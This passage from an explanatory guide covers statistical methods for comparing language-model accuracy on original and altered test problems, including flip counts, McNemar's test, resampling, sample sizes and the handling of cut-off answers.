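discounted cumulative accuracy = Σ *pₜ*(1 − *t*/*T*), for *t* from 0 to *T*.

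With a tolerance of 10, each of C's answers earns 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. C therefore ties with A, which was exactly right four times and completely wrong once.

Partial credit can also reward guessing. If teams' totals for a quarter were spread evenly from 16 to 36 points, a model that always answered 26 would score 48% with a tolerance of 10, without reading the plays. On real quarters, Llama-3-8B scored 41.5%, GPT-3.5-Turbo 29.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 18.6%. Gemini had the highest exact-match score of the three, so the choice of measure can reverse a ranking.

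The published scores also don't quite fit the published formula. With a tolerance of 1, an answer that is off by 1 should earn nothing, so the score should equal exact match. Yet Hu and colleagues report 72% for Claude 3 Opus at that tolerance and 67% for exact match. Their program may have divided by *T* + 1.

### Comparing the original and altered versions

Two common measures compare accuracy before and after a change:

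gap = accuracy on the originals − accuracy on the altered problems

error ratio = share wrong on the altered problems / share wrong on the originals.

If a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the gap is 10 points and the error ratio is 20/10 = 2. Both measures leave out how many individual answers changed. For that, the tester counts flips in each direction, and the two counts give the gap:

gap = (pairs right only on the original − pairs right only on the altered version) / all pairs.

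The leaderboard for MemoReason, the test with invented Wikipedia passages, shows why a tester should report all of these measures. Tighidet and colleagues rank nine models by accuracy on the invented passages. The table shows five of them, with flips converted to shares of all pairs.

| Rank and model | Original texts | Invented texts | Gap (points) | Error ratio | Right only on the original | Right only on the invented text |
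|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67% | 92.30% | 3.37 | 1.78 | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| 2. GPT-OSS-120B | 93.67% | 90.28% | 3.38 | 1.53 | 5.9% | 2.5% |
| 6. Gemma-4-26B | 87.25% | 85.91% | 1.34 | 1.11 | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| 7. Llama-3.1-8B | 78.25% | 76.88% | 1.37 | 1.06 | 6.9% | 5.5% |
| 8. OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.92% | 75.61% | 5.31 | 1.28 | 13.7% | 8.3% |

Claude has the highest accuracy, but its error rate rises by a factor of 1.78, from 4.33% to 7.70%, the largest rise of the nine models. Llama's gap is only 1.37 points, but it ranks seventh because it gets almost a quarter of the questions wrong in either version. Its small gap also doesn't reflect how often its results changed between versions, since about 12% of its pairs flipped, compared with 7% of Claude's.

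The error ratio makes strong models look fragile. Suppose the invented texts made every model fail 4% of the questions it would otherwise get right. Claude's error ratio would be 1.88 and Llama's 1.14, because Claude makes fewer mistakes to begin with.

If a template has several versions, a tester can also report the worst case:

worst-case accuracy = templates with every version solved / all templates.

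This measure shows whether a model is reliable, but the score falls as the number of versions grows. A model with a 90% chance of solving any version will solve all ten versions of a template about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), even if none of the changes affects it. A fair baseline is how often the model solves the original problem in all of ten reruns.

Some tests make a change more severe in steps. Golsefid reports a "collapse point", the lowest severity at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's own score on the originals. For o4-mini, which solved 98% of the originals, the threshold is 78.4%. The difference between 79% and 78% would therefore decide whether a result counts as a collapse, so the full curve of accuracy against severity is more informative.

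### Counting repeated answers

The shortcut rate measures how often a wrong answer is the old one:

shortcut rate = wrong answers equal to the original answer / all wrong answers to altered problems.

If a model gives 20 wrong answers to altered parking problems and 8 of them match the original answer, the rate of repeated answers is 40%. This rate doesn't reflect the number of mistakes, so a model that repeats the original answer in one of two mistakes has a higher rate than a model that repeats it in 40 of 100.

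Tighidet and colleagues calculate their rate differently. For each question, they take the share of mistakes that repeat the old answer, counting questions with no mistakes as zero, and then average over all the questions. For example, suppose a model is tested on 100 questions. It repeats the old answer on all ten versions of one question, makes one unrelated mistake on each of ten others, and gets everything else right. Half of its 20 mistakes are repeated answers, but the average share per question is 1%.

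MemoReason's published rates of 1.0% to 3.2% are therefore not plain shares of wrong answers. Claude's rate of 2.0% over 300 reasoning questions is equivalent to 6 questions on which every mistake repeated the old answer. Claude repeated about 6 old answers if it failed only one version of each of those questions, and about 60 if it failed all ten. So repeated answers make up between 2% and 19% of its 325 mistakes, and the earlier estimate of 7 is close to the minimum. Even 60 would be only about a quarter of the roughly 230 mistakes that the invented texts added, so answer recall still cannot explain most of them.

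### The selection trap

Testing only the problems that a model solved at first can make a harmless alteration look harmful, because some of those first answers were lucky. Testers often do this because there seems little point in altering a problem the model cannot do. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each problem, it will fail about 10% of the ones it solved when it tries them again unchanged. A tester who altered those problems would see accuracy fall from 100% to about 90% even if the alteration had no effect, and might blame the alteration.

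The size of the effect depends on how consistent the model is. Suppose it always solves 80 of 100 problems and has an even chance on each of the other 20. It will typically solve 90 the first time and 85 of those 90 again, a fall of 5.6%. The fall would be 10% if the model had a 90% chance on every problem. The average success rate is 90% in both cases, so the tester cannot use accuracy alone to correct for selection.

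Setting a model to choose the most likely next token every time reduces the variation between runs but doesn't remove it. *Phantom Gains* (2026) ran an unchanged model twice this way on 200 problems from MATH-500. Between the two runs, 7.5% of the answers switched between right and wrong, with nine becoming wrong and six becoming right. Much of the variation came from the server handling many requests at once. When it handled them one at a time, the number of answers that switched fell from 16 to 4.

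Testing only the problems a model has already solved can overstate the effect of altering them. Evaluators can avoid this by keeping every pair of original and altered problems, or by rerunning the selected originals and using the new score as the baseline. If a model solves 92% of the selected originals on the rerun and 75% of the altered versions, the change accounts for about 17 points of the 25-point drop from the initial 100%.

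Han and colleagues reported no such rerun for their new names and number formats. They also counted flips in only one direction, so readers cannot work out how far average accuracy fell.

Reruns may not be enough, because any change to the wording can affect which problems a model solves. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that scores hardly moved when models repeated the same tasks, but varied about 58 times as much for one model and 11 times as much for another when the prompt changed. The prompt changes affected which tasks the models passed more than how many they passed. Unlike a plain rerun, a control edit includes this kind of variation in the baseline.

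### Testing pairs instead of averages

Once flips are counted, a simple test can show whether chance plausibly explains the difference between the two versions. In the earlier example, where a model falls from 90 to 80 right answers out of 100, the model got 14 problems right only in the original version and 4 only in the altered version. If the alteration had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Eighteen coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 14 to 4 only about 3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

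This is McNemar's test. It excludes the other 82 pairs because they don't show which version is harder. The software in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) does the exact calculation when there are fewer than 25 flips and uses an approximation when there are more.

Pairing each problem with its altered copy also makes a test more sensitive, because it removes the variation caused by some problems being hard in any version. Miller (2024) argues in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* for comparing two models on the same questions for the same reason. By Miller's formula, if the two sets of scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

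The original and altered scores have to cover the same set of problems. In Golsefid's test, phi4-mini scored 72% on the originals but 78% on padded versions, in a measure that gives more weight to heavier padding. Padding may have helped, but the automatic checks also rejected some of the altered problems, and the remaining ones may have been easier.

### When several versions are related

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) tested models that locate items on a computer screen. Changing the screen's visual style flipped 698 of 4,680 predictions, 378 from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right. If the predictions were all independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The paper nevertheless reports no statistically distinguishable change in accuracy, probably because the predictions came from several models and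 prompt settings, so a single awkward screen could have caused many of the flips.

The same problem arises when a tester makes ten versions from one template. If a flaw in the template makes the model fail all ten, the failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Miller calculated the effect for DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in an average, was 1.34 points when the calculation accounted for shared passages and 0.44 points when it treated every question as independent.

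Tighidet and colleagues deal with this by resampling whole documents. They draw 100 documents at random from the 100 in the test, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and keep each document's questions and versions together. They calculate the gap for the new set, then repeat the process many times. The middle 95% of the results gives the margin of error. For word problems, a tester would resample templates in the same way.

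The whole procedure is worth checking on data where the right conclusion is known. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same model. A sound analysis should show a significant difference in only about 5% of such comparisons. If the rate is much higher, the margins of error are too narrow.

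### How many pairs are enough

Before running a test, the tester should work out what size of gap it could detect. For independent pairs with one answer to each version, Miller's formula simplifies to approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *f* / *g*²,

where *n* is the number of pairs, *f* the share that flip and *g* the gap. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that a change with no effect will produce a false alarm 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting a real gap of size *g*.

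To detect a gap of 3 points when 10% of pairs flip, the tester needs 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.03² ≈ 870 pairs. If 20% flip, the tester needs about 1,740. Detecting a gap of 1 point with 10% flips takes about 7,840 pairs. With 100 pairs and 10% flips, the tester can reliably detect only gaps of about 9 points or more. By the same calculation, the test with 159 geometry problems could reliably have detected only gaps of about 7 points or more.

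These numbers apply to independent pairs. Ten versions of each of 87 templates also make 870 pairs, but they usually contain less information. If all ten versions of a template always flipped together, the 870 pairs would contain only as much information as 87 independent pairs.

Asking each question several times also helps, because it averages out random variation in the model's answers. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. But more answers to the same questions can't make up for too few questions, since those questions may be unusual.

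*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the usual formulas for error bars are inadequate for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred problems. For example, if a model solves all 30 problems in a contest, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, puts the model's true accuracy between 89% and 100%.

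### Ceilings and comparisons between models

When a model solves almost every problem in both versions, as the reasoning models did in the soccer shootout, the gap is close to zero even if the change would affect its accuracy on harder problems. The gap is also small for a very weak model, because it has little accuracy to lose.

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) compared the noise in several benchmarks and found that a model's accuracy also affects how much its answers vary. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem, the probability that two runs disagree is 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 50% when *p* is 50%, 18% when it is 90% and 2% when it is 99%. Each model therefore needs its own rerun, because a flip rate of 10% could be ordinary variation for one model and a clear effect for another.

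Testing many models makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, an average of one will be significant even if no change has any effect. Holm's method corrects for this by setting stricter thresholds for the smallest *p*-values. With nine models, the smallest must be below 0.05/9, the next below 0.05/8 and so on. Once a *p*-value misses its threshold, it and all larger ones count as not significant. Chandrahas applied this method to the scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Even with 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. A paired test might have separated some of these neighbours, but it requires results for each question, and only average scores were public.

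A significant gap for one model and a non-significant gap for another do not show that the models differ. Tighidet and colleagues found that Claude was 3.5 points more likely to lose a right answer on the invented texts than to gain one (interval 2.0 to 4.9). For Llama, the difference was 1.6 points (−0.6 to 3.9). Only Claude's result is significant, but the two intervals overlap widely. A tester would have to test the difference between the models directly to claim that Claude depends more on familiar content. *Measured or Real?* (2026) recommends intervals wide enough to cover every gap in a comparison at once, and treats declining to name a winner as a legitimate result.

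### Answers that are missing or unreadable

The tester should count refusals, blanks and responses cut off at the output limit separately from wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 original problems right and 10 wrong, but on the altered versions it gets 80 right, 10 wrong and 10 cut off. The 10-point drop comes entirely from the cut-off responses. Excluding them gives an accuracy of 80/90 = 89%, but this may be too generous, because responses to long and difficult problems are the most likely to be cut off. Reporting both 80% and 89% avoids having to choose between them.

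A strict answer format can also exaggerate the effect of a change. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) added a single word to questions and allowed models only one token for the answer. Random words such as "banana" reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 59% to 46%. Under this limit, a model that starts by commenting on the stray word fails because it has no tokens left for the answer. When models could answer freely, the effects of added words were smaller and mostly not significant.

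Lenient marking has risks too. Golsefid's program looks for an answer in the requested format and, if it finds none, takes the last number in the response. If a model wrote "She pays $31, not $42" without the requested format, such a program would record 42, turning a correct answer into a mistake that looks like recall. The simplest way to find such cases is to read a sample of the responses marked wrong.

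### Matching patterns to explanations

A single score can't show why a model failed, but combinations of results make some explanations more likely than others. The last column gives another possible explanation or a way to test for one.

| Pattern in the results | Explanation it favours | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers equal the old answer, even when the usual method would give a different one | Recall of the answer | Whether small numbers make matches likely by chance |
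| Wrong answers equal what the usual method gives for the new problem | Recall of a method, or a habit | Whether the model understood the new rule |
| The model passes the comprehension check but fails the problem | Trouble applying the rule | Whether the problem has also become harder |
| Accuracy falls with invented names, and few wrong answers equal the old one | Loss of help from familiar content | Whether people also find the new version harder |
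| Accuracy falls when real names have false facts, but not when the names are invented | Knowledge conflict | Whether the model took the false fact for a misprint |
| Errors grow with length, on new problems as well as published ones | Lost items or accumulated slips | Whether longer answers reached the output limit |
| Padding or rewording removes a model's advantage on published problems over equally hard new ones | Recall that depends on recognising the problem | Whether the two sets really are equally hard |
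| The control edit causes as many failures as the real change | Sensitivity to wording in general | Whether the control edit kept the meaning |
| Flips go both ways about equally, as often as on a rerun | Ordinary variation | Whether the test had enough pairs to detect a gap |
| Blank, refused or cut-off responses account for the gap | Output limits, format or refusals | Whether the gap remains with a higher limit or a looser format |
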